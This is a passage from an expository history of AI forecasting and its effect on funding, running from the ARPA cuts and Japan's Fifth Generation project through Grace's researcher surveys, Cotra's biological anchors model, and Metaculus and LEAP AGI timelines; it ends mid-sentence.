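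### The American turn to military missions

In the United States, the pressure on AI funding came largely from politics. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research with a "direct and apparent" military use. Haigh dates an explicit ban on ARPA funding for non-military work to 1973. Supporters of these restrictions, which applied to far more than AI, were worried about the military's influence over universities.

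Also in 1969, Lawrence Roberts took over the ARPA office that funded computing. He gave AI its own budget line, so his staff had to defend it to the Pentagon and Congress, and they began to ask researchers for interim reports and tangible results. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand speech, against the advice of a committee that Pierce chaired. The goal was a system that could understand a few speakers using a vocabulary of 1,000 words in a quiet room. One system from Carnegie came close to the goal and may have exceeded it. But the agency had not settled in advance exactly how to test the systems, so the precise target and deadline did not protect the researchers. After a dispute over the results, the agency ended the programme without the planned second phase.

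Lighthill's report also prompted the Defense Department to set up a panel to review ARPA's AI programme. The agency moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. American researchers disagreed about how much the British report mattered. Saul Amarel, a computer scientist, said "it didn't affect this country".

### Whether AI funding collapsed

In the usual account, researchers promised human-level machines, the predicted dates passed without them, and disillusioned funders brought on the first "AI winter" in about 1974. Garvey gives a version of this account and quotes Moravec, who said that ARPA cut contracts worth $2 million a year "to almost nothing" to teach researchers a lesson. The National Research Council, by contrast, found that the flow of ARPA money to AI at Carnegie, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". Both may be right if the agency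 cut a few contracts severely and kept its total spending steady. The council relied mainly on published histories and interviews, and a year-by-year record from ARPA's files would be stronger evidence than either account.

Haigh doubts that there was a general collapse. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for American computer scientists, had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, and students may have joined while the elite laboratories were short of money, but the increase is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. Haigh suggests that histories of AI overstate the slump because most of the people who wrote memoirs came from those laboratories.

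Muehlhauser's review weakens the usual account in another way. He accepts that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some founders expected human-level machines within a couple of decades. But he concludes that people commonly exaggerate how extreme the best-known forecasts were, and that Simon and Minsky did not persuade most of their contemporaries. He guesses that an analyst for a funder such as ARPA who spent more than 40 hours on the question would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. If funders never fully believed the dates, they can't have been very surprised when the forecasts failed. However, his review did not cover how funding rose and fell in response to hype, so it is better evidence of what people believed than of what they funded.

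The missed dates may have had a clearer effect on forecasting itself. By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had realised how hard human-level intelligence would be, and had become wary of saying when it would arrive. In a collection of published predictions that Muehlhauser examined, only three individual forecasts of human-level AI date from 1971 to 1992. The collection is small and probably incomplete, but it is consistent with the histories. Moravec made two of the three forecasts and the AI scientist David Waltz made the other. Both worked from trends in computing power, whereas Simon in 1957 had worked from how quickly AI programs were improving.

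## Japan's ten-year Fifth Generation plan, 1981 to 1992

By the late 1970s most Western AI researchers had stopped attaching dates to their predictions, but in October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) held a conference in Tokyo to announce a national project to build computers that would reason, converse and translate, with prototypes expected in about ten years. By early 1984 the United States, Britain and the European Community had all started large computing programmes, which together cost several times as much as Japan's. Japan's project clearly influenced those budgets, but there is much less evidence that its ten-year date did.

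### The plan and its targets

In 1979 the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body backed by government and industry, set up the committee that produced the plan. The committee's members came from universities, government laboratories and companies such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and Toshiba. They published their conclusions in JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). The name "Fifth Generation" implied a break with four earlier generations of hardware, from vacuum tubes to microchips.

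Existing computers mainly did arithmetic. The new ones would draw conclusions from stored facts and rules, a method called logic programming. For example, a program could infer that Anna is Carla's grandmother from the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The committee estimated that current machines made 10,000 to 100,000 such inferences a second. It wanted the new machines to make 100 million to a billion, at least a thousand times as many.

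It also set targets for what the computers would do for their users:

| Task | Interim target | Final target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 5,000 words | 100,000 words in several languages, 90% accurate, at 30% or less of the human cost |
| Answering specialist questions | 2,000 words and 1,000 rules | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules |
| Typing from speech | Simple sentences, up to several thousand words | About 10,000 words, correcting its own errors |
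| Playing the board game Go | Weak amateur | Strong amateur |

The committee planned to complete prototypes in "the target year of 1990" and expected the machines to be widely used in the 1990s. Most of these targets were much easier to check than Simon's 1957 forecasts.

The committee was also more cautious than its reputation suggests. It wrote that rigid targets were difficult to set for long-term research, and proposed to review progress every three or four years and change the final target if necessary. It considered discovering a dead end early as important as a success. Its ultimate aim was to process knowledge to a standard comparable with the human brain, through a series of steps that went beyond the ten-year plan.

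National ambition was one of the project's stated motives. The committee wrote that Japan no longer needed to "chase the more developed countries" and should lead. It hoped the project would help Japan meet international competition and give it "bargaining power". It also recommended publicity abroad to prevent misconceptions and stimulate enthusiasm.

### Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book

Two Americans did much of the publicity for the plan. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and former doctoral student of Simon's, was the leading promoter of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists to problems such as diagnosing infections. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, a book about the plan and the danger it posed to American computing.

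In an extract printed by Creative Computing (1984), Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that the Japanese were "planning the miracle product", knowledge, which they would sell as other nations sold energy or food. The extract gave little sign that the plan was a research project whose targets might change.

In *Computers that think in Japanese?*, a New Zealand newspaper review, Birss called Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book a call to arms by writers who had watched American steel and car makers take "a hammering" and feared that computing would be next. The British electronics entrepreneur Clive Sinclair endorsed the book with the warning, "If we lose, we are out of the game." John McCarthy's calmer draft, *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), describes the Fifth Generation project as one Japanese attempt to stop copying and produce a share of the world's science.

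Feigenbaum stood to gain if Washington believed his warning, though that does not make it insincere. He had co-founded companies that sold expert systems, his laboratory depended on federal grants, and the book called for a national centre for the kind of research he did.

The warning reached Washington around the time the House Committee on Science and Technology held hearings on supercomputers, on 15 and 16 November 1983. The committee's chairman, Don Fuqua, spoke of "the desire to be number 1" and said that Japan was "threatening our entire computer industry". American companies had built 85 of the 87 most powerful computers then running outside the communist countries. Press coverage quoted Fuqua alongside Feigenbaum, who complained that the United States had the ability to beat Japan but lacked the resolve. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the MIT laboratory that had grown out of Project MAC,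 had already told *Newsweek* that another Pearl Harbor was waiting to happen.

The hearings, however, covered supercomputers, which did arithmetic very fast for work such as weather forecasting. Japan had a separate national project to build them. *Introduction to the fifth generation* mentions that project and a third, in robotics, alongside the Fifth Generation project. Congress was reacting to Japanese computing in general, and the book gave lawmakers a vivid example.

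### Strategic Computing

The largest American response came from DARPA, which was called ARPA until 1972. In October 1983 it published a plan for a ten-year, $1 billion programme. The goals included computers that could see, understand speech and reason. To interest the armed forces, DARPA chose three demonstrations: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army, and a system to help the Navy manage air battles.

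Many people saw DARPA's Strategic Computing programme as an answer to Japan. Four months before DARPA published its plan, *Science News* ran the headline "U.S. Challenges Japan in Planned 'New-Generation' Computers" (1983). The official reasons were military. The executive summary of DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) begins, "To meet the challenge of certain critical problems in defense". Advisers who studied the military uses of such computers for the Pentagon called Japan's effort "closely related", but said they had not been asked to study the competition.

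The National Research Council attributes Strategic Computing to a decade of pressure on DARPA to fund work with a visible military use, and does not cite Japan as a cause. By the council's figures, total federal spending on AI research grew from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and about three-fifths of the increase came from outside Strategic Computing.

These explanations are compatible, since DARPA had its own reasons to want a large computing programme and Japan's plan made it easier to persuade Congress to fund one. The headline and the hearings are good evidence of how people argued for money, but they do not show that DARPA would have asked for less if MITI had not announced its plan.

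### MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT

American companies also responded to the Japanese plan. In 1982 William Norris, the head of the computer maker Control Data, brought rivals together to found the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium owned by its members. It set up in Austin, Texas, under Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral who had directed the National Security Agency, and spent roughly $60 million a year in the mid-1980s. Such cooperation risked breaking antitrust law. Congress reduced that risk with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, partly in response to the threat from Japan.

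Britain had the most direct link with the Tokyo announcement. Japan had invited it to join the project, and in October 1981 the Department of Industry sent a mission of academics, officials and business people to the conference. ICL, Britain's main computer maker, was negotiating with Fujitsu in order to survive, and those talks suggested that the two countries could collaborate only in narrow areas. Ministers then asked a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom to propose a national programme. It reported in September 1982, and the government approved the Alvey programme the following spring. The programme was worth £350 million over five years. The state paid £200 million and industry paid the rest. Part of the money went to AI, which had been short of funds in Britain since the Lighthill report.

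The European Community adopted the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology (ESPRIT) in February 1984. Its first phase was worth 1.5 billion European Currency Units, and companies paid half. Japan was a large part of the argument for the programme, but so was IBM's dominance of Europe's computer market. Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, had begun bringing together the heads of Europe's twelve largest electronics companies around the time Japan was preparing its plan.

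Smaller countries followed. The Swedish Institute of Computer Science was founded in 1985, with support from the telephone company Ericsson, in response to the institute that ran Japan's project. A review the Canadian government published in 1984 recommended a substantial national effort on expert systems, but warned that machine translation was extremely difficult and needed modest goals.

### What Japan built

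MITI's project began in April 1982 at a new research centre in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). According to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993), it employed about 100 young engineers and cost ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million. Popular histories often say that Japan set aside $850 million, about twice as much. Even the lower figure is generous, because it uses a rate of about 130 yen to the dollar, and a dollar bought well over 200 yen in the early 1980s. The National Research Council's figures imply that Strategic Computing, the American response, spent about $435 million on AI in its first five years alone, more than the entire Japanese project that had alarmed Congress.

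ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes three stages. Researchers first built machines that made inferences one at a time, then learned to divide the work among many processors, and finally wrote software for the resulting machines. MITI set the budget for each stage according to what the previous one had achieved. By the end, ICOT had several parallel inference machines with about 1,000 processors in total, an operating system to run them, and KL1, a programming language that let a program use hundreds of processors without the programmer planning every detail.

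The project succeeded as engineering. ICOT's theorem prover ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one, which is 86% of the best possible speedup. In a 1993 evaluation, Feigenbaum and the computer scientist Howard Shrobe put the project's speed at about 150 million inferences a second, within the range planned in 1981.

The applications fell far short of the plan's goals. ICOT's list of achievements includes a legal reasoning system, a system that wrote programs, and databases for biology. It does not include the 100,000-word translator or the typewriter that took dictation, and it mentions natural language only as a field for future work. Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that the applications had remained demonstrations. They also thought that ICOT's reliance on a non-mainstream programming language had disappointed the manufacturers who were supposed to use its work.

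When the project closed in March 1993 after eleven years, ICOT declared that it had "achieved its initial goal". ICOT then spent two more years adapting its software to ordinary computers, tacitly admitting that few people would buy the special machines.

Journalists judged the project by its original promises. In June 1992 Andrew Pollack reported in the *New York Times*, under the headline "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation", that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japanese computer companies wanted. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, call such criticism misplaced because the aim was basic research for the international community and "never" industrial competitiveness. The 1981 plan contradicts them, since it listed international competition among the problems that the computers would help Japan to meet.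 The planners also promised contributions to world science, and ICOT could fairly claim to have made some.

### What happened to the foreign programmes

DARPA's Strategic Computing program, which ran from 1983 to 1993 (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002), also missed its most visible targets. Contractors struggled to meet the milestones for the big demonstrations because the AI did not work well enough or because they could not fit it into larger systems. Expert systems proved brittle when circumstances changed. Cheap general-purpose workstations, which had also made ICOT's hardware unattractive, destroyed the market for LISP machines, expensive computers designed to run AI programs. DARPA shifted its emphasis in advanced computing towards problems such as weather modelling.

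Britain let Alvey end in 1990 and declined to fund a successor on the scale an official committee had recommended. MCC lasted until 2000 but moved towards shorter projects as its members lost patience with long-term research. ESPRIT did best. Its second phase began in 1988 at about twice the size of the first, and the programme continued until the late 1990s. It had spread its money over microelectronics, software and factory automation, so the disappointments of AI affected it less.

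Japan's failure did not cause these cuts. Strategic Computing was in trouble years before ICOT closed, and ESPRIT grew while the Japanese project was falling behind. Each programme's funding seems to have depended on its own results and its funders' politics.

### The date and the other causes

Simon had also promised results within ten years, but no government had started a rival programme in reply. Governments responded to MITI's plan because Japan's record gave them good reason to believe it would be carried out. From 1976 to 1980 MITI had organised Japanese companies to develop advanced chips together, and by the end of 1981 they had captured about 70% of the market for the newest memory chips. Japan had also overtaken the United States as the largest maker of cars. In the mid-1980s a computer scientist at the University of Calgary wrote that Japan's credibility was "legitimating much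 related research in the West", and recalled researchers' surprise at the announcement.

Trade rivalry would probably have produced some of this spending anyway. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, explained why House committees had asked it to study American research in information technology. The reasons included "strong foreign competition" and the restructuring of the telephone industry, neither of which depended on a Japanese deadline.

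Researchers also used the plan to ask for money they already wanted, and officials used it to defend programmes they already favoured. People could argue that a rival nation was about to win without believing the forecast in detail, and American AI companies later made the same argument about China.

The date may still have made a general worry more urgent in a way that trade figures could not. The ten-year plan set out a schedule in stages, and a government that hoped to match prototypes due in 1990 had to start years earlier. That would help explain why Britain approved a programme within about eighteen months of the Tokyo conference. This is an inference, because the officials quoted here spoke of competition, leadership and defence, and none of them mentioned 1990.

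## Surveys of AI researchers and the biological anchors model

MITI named one target year for its prototypes, but other forecasters have given odds for several years at once. Two of these efforts became standard references. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led a series of surveys of AI researchers, and Ajeya Cotra built the biological anchors model in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The press and official reports cited the surveys, mostly for one or two dates. Cotra's model had fewer readers, but some of them were deciding which AI research to fund.

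### Asking researchers for odds

The 1972 survey of computer scientists does not seem to have asked respondents how confident they were, and Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on human-level machines before 2005. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent four groups of experts a short questionnaire that asked for probabilities as well as dates. They reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

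Grace's team ran its first survey in 2016 and its second in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, from October 2023. The team wrote to people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues. They kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views would not be more likely to respond, and they offered $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people they reached, 2,778 replied, or 15%. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in October 2025.

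Each person who answered a timing question gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Half of them, chosen at random, said how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of the event happening within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, which gave a probability for every year, and then averaged the curves. "A 50% chance by 2047" therefore means that the respondents' probabilities for 2047 average 50%, which can be true even if few of them had that year in mind.

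| Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

The second date was 69 years later than the first, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys had also produced gaps of more than 60 years. It should be no later, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the gaps exist.

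They suggest several possible reasons. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered about occupations had also just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or estimated when employers would actually replace their staff, although both questions told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. The two sets of questions differed in all these ways at once, so the survey cannot show which difference mattered.

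Averaging can also turn a modest disagreement into a large gap between dates. Suppose 51% of respondents are certain that an event will happen in 2030 and the rest are certain of 2100. The average probability reaches 50% in 2030. If two respondents in every hundred switch from 2030 to 2100, it does not reach 50% until 2100. The real answers were less extreme, but the average for occupations rises so slowly, taking 79 years to go from 10% to 50%, that a difference of five percentage points moves the date by about a decade. The two 10% dates are only ten years apart.

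The form of the question also mattered. People who gave years for fixed probabilities put the 50% point for tasks 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The published 2047 estimate weights the two groups equally. The 17-year gap between the groups is larger than the 13-year shift since 2022 that made the survey newsworthy. The shift still looks real, because even the later answer was sooner than the previous survey's 37 years.

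### From a distribution to a headline

The paper's abstract gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 of machines outperforming people at every task, "if science continues undisrupted". When the journal version came out, the business news site PYMNTS gave only the 2047 date in its headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. A subheading said that human-level AI "May Arrive Decades Earlier Than Expected", although the date for tasks had moved by only 13 years. The article gave both probabilities and the later date of 2116, but it treated the gap between 2047 and 2116 as evidence of "a long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation".

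Sarma and colleagues made the same mistake in their RAND report, writing that the later estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The survey asked only when machines could be built to do the work. Their explanation is attractive because it makes two conflicting answers look like consecutive stages of one forecast. The report is otherwise cautious with such figures, and advises planners against treating forecasts as "point estimates to optimize around".

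Finland's foreign ministry had already cited Müller and Bostrom's survey in a 2017 report on existential risk, written with help from the Oxford institute where Bostrom worked. According to a passage of the report quoted in the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the median expert in the 2014 survey saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The ministry left out the spread of answers but warned about the small sample and selection bias.

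The survey's figures for the risk of human extinction lose even more when someone picks out one of them. Grace's team put three versions of the question to different people:

| Probability of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
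| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the last answer should not be higher than the first. A writer could accurately report that researchers put the risk at 5%, 10%, 16% or 19%. Readers could not tell from any of these figures that between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave a probability of at least 10%.

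The headline and the two reports show that the surveys reached a wide audience, but not that anyone spent money or changed a policy because of them.

### How biological anchors produces a date

Cotra's report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, bases its forecast on computation instead of opinion. Cotra defines "transformative AI" as software with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution, which would mean the world economy growing about ten times as fast, or 20–30% a year.

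The model first estimates how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Nobody knew the number, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, called "anchors". One is the computation that a human brain does while a person grows up. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in thirty years, or roughly a billion seconds. Cotra's median for this anchor was about 10²⁸, ten thousand times more, to allow for machines learning less efficiently than people. Other anchors assume an artificial neural network that does as much computation as the brain, and estimate how much training it would need. Those estimates depend on whether the network can learn from tasks that last seconds or needs much longer ones. The largest anchor is the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, which Cotra estimated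 by counting only nematode worms because other animals added so little.

She gave each anchor a weight, for a total of 90%, and left the other 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. The weighted mixture is a probability distribution over the number of operations required.

The next step is to estimate what a developer could afford in each future year, which depends on how much companies will spend and how cheap computing becomes. Better algorithms also make each operation go further. For any year *t*:

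P(transformative AI by *t*) = P(*R* ≤ *Aₜ* × *Eₜ*)

Here *R* is the number of operations required with 2020 methods, *Aₜ* is the number a developer can afford in year *t*, and *Eₜ* is the number of 2020 operations each of those is worth. If 30% of the distribution for *R* lies below what a developer can afford in 2040, the model gives a 30% chance of arrival by 2040. It thus uses affordable computation as a proxy for the date of arrival, a choice Cotra discusses in the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021).

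### From 2050 to 2040, and then 2030

In 2020 the model gave roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, according to Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). By 2022 her own forecast was 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, a median of about 2040 and 60% by 2050. The main reason for the change was that she had previously pictured a system able to do nearly everything remote workers do, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the automated researchers could soon produce the remaining capabilities. In *AI Timelines*, a debate from November 2023, her median for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was 13 years away. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said four years, and Ege Erdil of the research organisation Epoch said 40.

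Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, finds that Cotra got most of the structure right. Progress came from larger training runs, and she roughly foresaw the growth in spending. Her large error was assuming, mainly on the basis of one study of image recognition, that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%. Effective computation grew about 10.7-fold a year rather than 3.6-fold.

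The assumed growth rate of training compute can shift the forecast by about a decade. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. Suppose that transformative AI needs a trillion times as many. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a developer reaches that level in about 22 years, or 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, the developer gets there in about 12 years, or 2032. Cotra's model has a later median partly because Cotra assumed that growth in spending would eventually slow. When the analyst John Crox put the newer growth figures into a 2023 successor to her model, the resulting date for AGI was 2030.

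Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist cited this in an early critique, arguing that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that the model used single values for some of its most important inputs, when ranges would have shown more of the uncertainty. The model's forecast covered a whole century but still appears overconfident, because it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now think most likely.

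Readers could replace the parts of the model they disagreed with. Kokotajlo called it the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines and argued that everyone should start from some variation of it. In a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a participant who appears to be Kokotajlo recalled changing the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could kill everyone, argued that if the same method can yield 2030 or 2050, people probably start with a hunch and look for numbers to match. The other participant answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both probably happen, and readers can't tell from a finished forecast whether the hunch or the numbers came first.

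### What the forecast did to grants

When Cotra (2020) released *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked people not to post its key graphics on social media because the estimates were "very much in flux" and did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". Her intended audience was small but controlled a lot of money. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) estimated that Open Philanthropy had $20 billion, probably the majority of the money in AI safety, and that the report was likely to affect millions of dollars of funding.

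Cotra's report could only have affected how Open Philanthropy spent money on a cause it had already chosen. Open Philanthropy lists a 2015 report on the risks of advanced AI among its key writings, and it commissioned Muehlhauser's 2016 study of old forecasts to improve its thinking about timelines.

In December 2025 Yudkowsky said that Cotra's report had done harm. He believed that long timelines and low estimates of the danger had controlled the foundation's grants, and recalled staff telling him that his institute's funding would depend on the view the report represented. He did not think the hedging excused the forecast, and objected that a carefully stated small probability can make inaction look reasonable. He compared it to a passenger on a sinking steamship who announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink within the next week, just as a few others may be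 starting to listen to the person shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats.

People who had worked with the foundation or received its money disagreed. One researcher accepted that its view in 2020 amounted to a median timeline of about 30 years, but said this had made little difference to grants for technical research, because funders prefer to act on the early scenarios, which they can influence more. Another participant had the impression that most of the foundation's AI safety money went to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years and risks above 10%.

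This is a reasonable way to use a distribution. Suppose a grant would do ten times as much good if transformative AI arrived by 2036 as it would if AI arrived later, when there would be more time to solve the same problems. With Cotra's 15% chance of an early arrival, about 64% of the grant's expected benefit comes from the early case. A funder whose median is 2050 could therefore still direct most of its money toward the early case, though it could not make this calculation from the median alone.

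The replies do not prove that Open Philanthropy reasoned in this way from Cotra's figures. Many of its staff had median forecasts shorter than 30 years, so they may have funded what they personally expected. According to another reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, eight well-known staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had plotted their own forecasts in 2017, and the middle one was 2034. Another participant had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. The replies are also recollections from years later, by people with a stake in how the grants are judged now, and nobody in the discussion gave the size of a grant or described one that would have gone elsewhere under a different forecast. The replies are still better evidence of influence than the surveys, because they come from people who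 saw the decisions being made.

One participant remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to the foundation said they took short timelines seriously, but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important enough to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

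## Metaculus and panels of forecasters

Grace's surveys come out a year or more apart, and people quote each one until the next. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, recalculates its forecasts as users change theirs and displays each result as a single calendar date. In late 2026 its forecast for the arrival of "general AI" was 15 April 2030. A date like that is much easier to repeat than a table of survey results, and people who repeat it often leave out the question the forecasters were answering.

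### One date from 1,900 people

Anyone can join Metaculus and submit a forecast. On a question about timing, each user spreads their probability over the possible years, and the site combines these forecasts into a "community prediction". Metaculus describes this as the median of users' forecasts weighted by recency, so a forecast from last week counts for more than one from last year.

A median does not depend on how extreme the outlying answers are. If five people expect an event in 2027, 2028, 2031, 2040 and 2090, the median is 2031. If the last person switches to 2190, the median stays at 2031, while the mean moves twenty years later.

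Metaculus users earn scores for their forecasts and do not bet money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* contrasts the site with betting exchanges such as Kalshi and explains that the scores encourage people to enter what they really believe. But users earn a score only when a question settles, and neither of the site's two main questions about the arrival of AGI has settled. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of settled forecasts among the weaknesses of the whole field.

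The forecasters also read each other's work. In November 2026 Metaculus's general AI page linked to a new forecast from Kokotajlo's group titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The page also lists factors that could change the date, including "The Act of forecasting changes the forecast itself".

### Four tests and a model car

Metaculus has two main questions about AGI. The "weak" one dates from January 2020, when Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four tests that one system must pass:

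- hold a typed conversation well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an old contest for chatbots that judges mistake for people;
- get at least 90% on sentences whose ambiguous pronouns only common sense can settle;
- beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten such exams;
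- learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

The system must also be able to explain what it is doing. Under the rules reprinted by Our World in Data (2023), developers can settle the question by demonstrating such a system or credibly stating that they have one. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it.

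The "general" question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has harder criteria. The system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation, conducted in text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it. It must average 90% on a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It must also control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from the instructions.

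These tests match the ordinary idea of AGI only loosely. A system could pass the four weak tests and be useless in most jobs, while one that could do most office work might fail because it had not been set up to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, and hundreds of other important open problems. Yet the median forecast date for "weakly general" AI was still September 2027.

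### How the medians moved

In 2020, forecasters on Metaculus thought AGI was about 50 years away. The table gives later medians, with the 25th to 75th percentile range in brackets where a record survives.

| Date of reading | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | |
| About 2023 | January 2026 | |
| End of 2024 | December 2026 (Sep 2025 – Oct 2029) | January 2032 (Jul 2027 – Apr 2043) |
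| February 2025 | | April 2030 (Oct 2026 – Apr 2038) |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | February 2033 (Mar 2029 – Jun 2041) |
| By October 2026 | September 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | November 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) |
| Late 2026 | | April 2030 |

Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI moved more than 16 years earlier in about a year, then stopped getting closer. It was two years away at the end of 2024, nearly two years away in July 2025, and two years away again in June 2026. Someone who had planned around December 2026 at the end of 2024 would have had to revise the date several times.

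The general median moved even more. Metaculus gave 1 January 2032 at the end of 2024, and within about two months the date was 21 months earlier. It then slipped to 2033 and stayed there until at least June 2026, when it was February 2033. By the end of 2026 it was back to April 2030, eleven days from where it had stood in February 2025. The day and month are therefore meaningless, and even the year is only a rough guide. However, the range covering the middle half of the forecast has narrowed from almost 16 years at the end of 2024 to less than nine.

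### What drops out in quotation

When the median forecast on the weak general AI question stood at January 2026, The Decoder, a technology news site, told its readers that such an AI should be able to do "all the tasks that a typical college graduate can easily perform". The question only requires an AI to pass four tests that such a graduate would find easy, so the article made a modest milestone sound close to AGI. The question was still open after January 2026 passed.

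TechBullion, a business site, reported that Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The article did not mention the model car or any other test for AGI. It also left out the last quarter of the probability, which then lay beyond 2040, so readers did not learn how late AGI might come.

A user of Manifold, where people bet with play money, set up the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* after the Metaculus median had reached October 2025. The market took its date from Metaculus but replaced its tests with agreement among "industry experts". One trader still bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the need for a single unified system, though the market required neither.

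Policy analysts have also had trouble with the dates. Sarma and colleagues, whose report is mainly for American policymakers, wrote in early 2026 that Metaculus forecasts had shifted from 50 years to five years from 2025, and noted that some of the questions include robotics. But five years matches the general median of February 2025, which had moved out to 2033 by October. By the time officials could read the figure, it was about three years earlier than the median. Late in 2026 the two happened to match again.

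These quotations are evidence of attention. None of them records a grant, an investment or a rule that followed from a Metaculus date.

### AGI in 2050 and AGI in 2027

LEAP, the expert panel that put AGI in 2050, defined it much more strictly than Metaculus did. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's eighth survey, conducted in April and May 2026. Under the survey's definition, the system must be on sale and must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that did this for accountants, lawyers and programmers but not for air traffic controllers would not count. A short footnote on the institute's page gives a looser definition, which is beating "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of tasks.

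The 2050 date also has a condition attached. The institute first asked for the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, *if* it did. The answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall chances:

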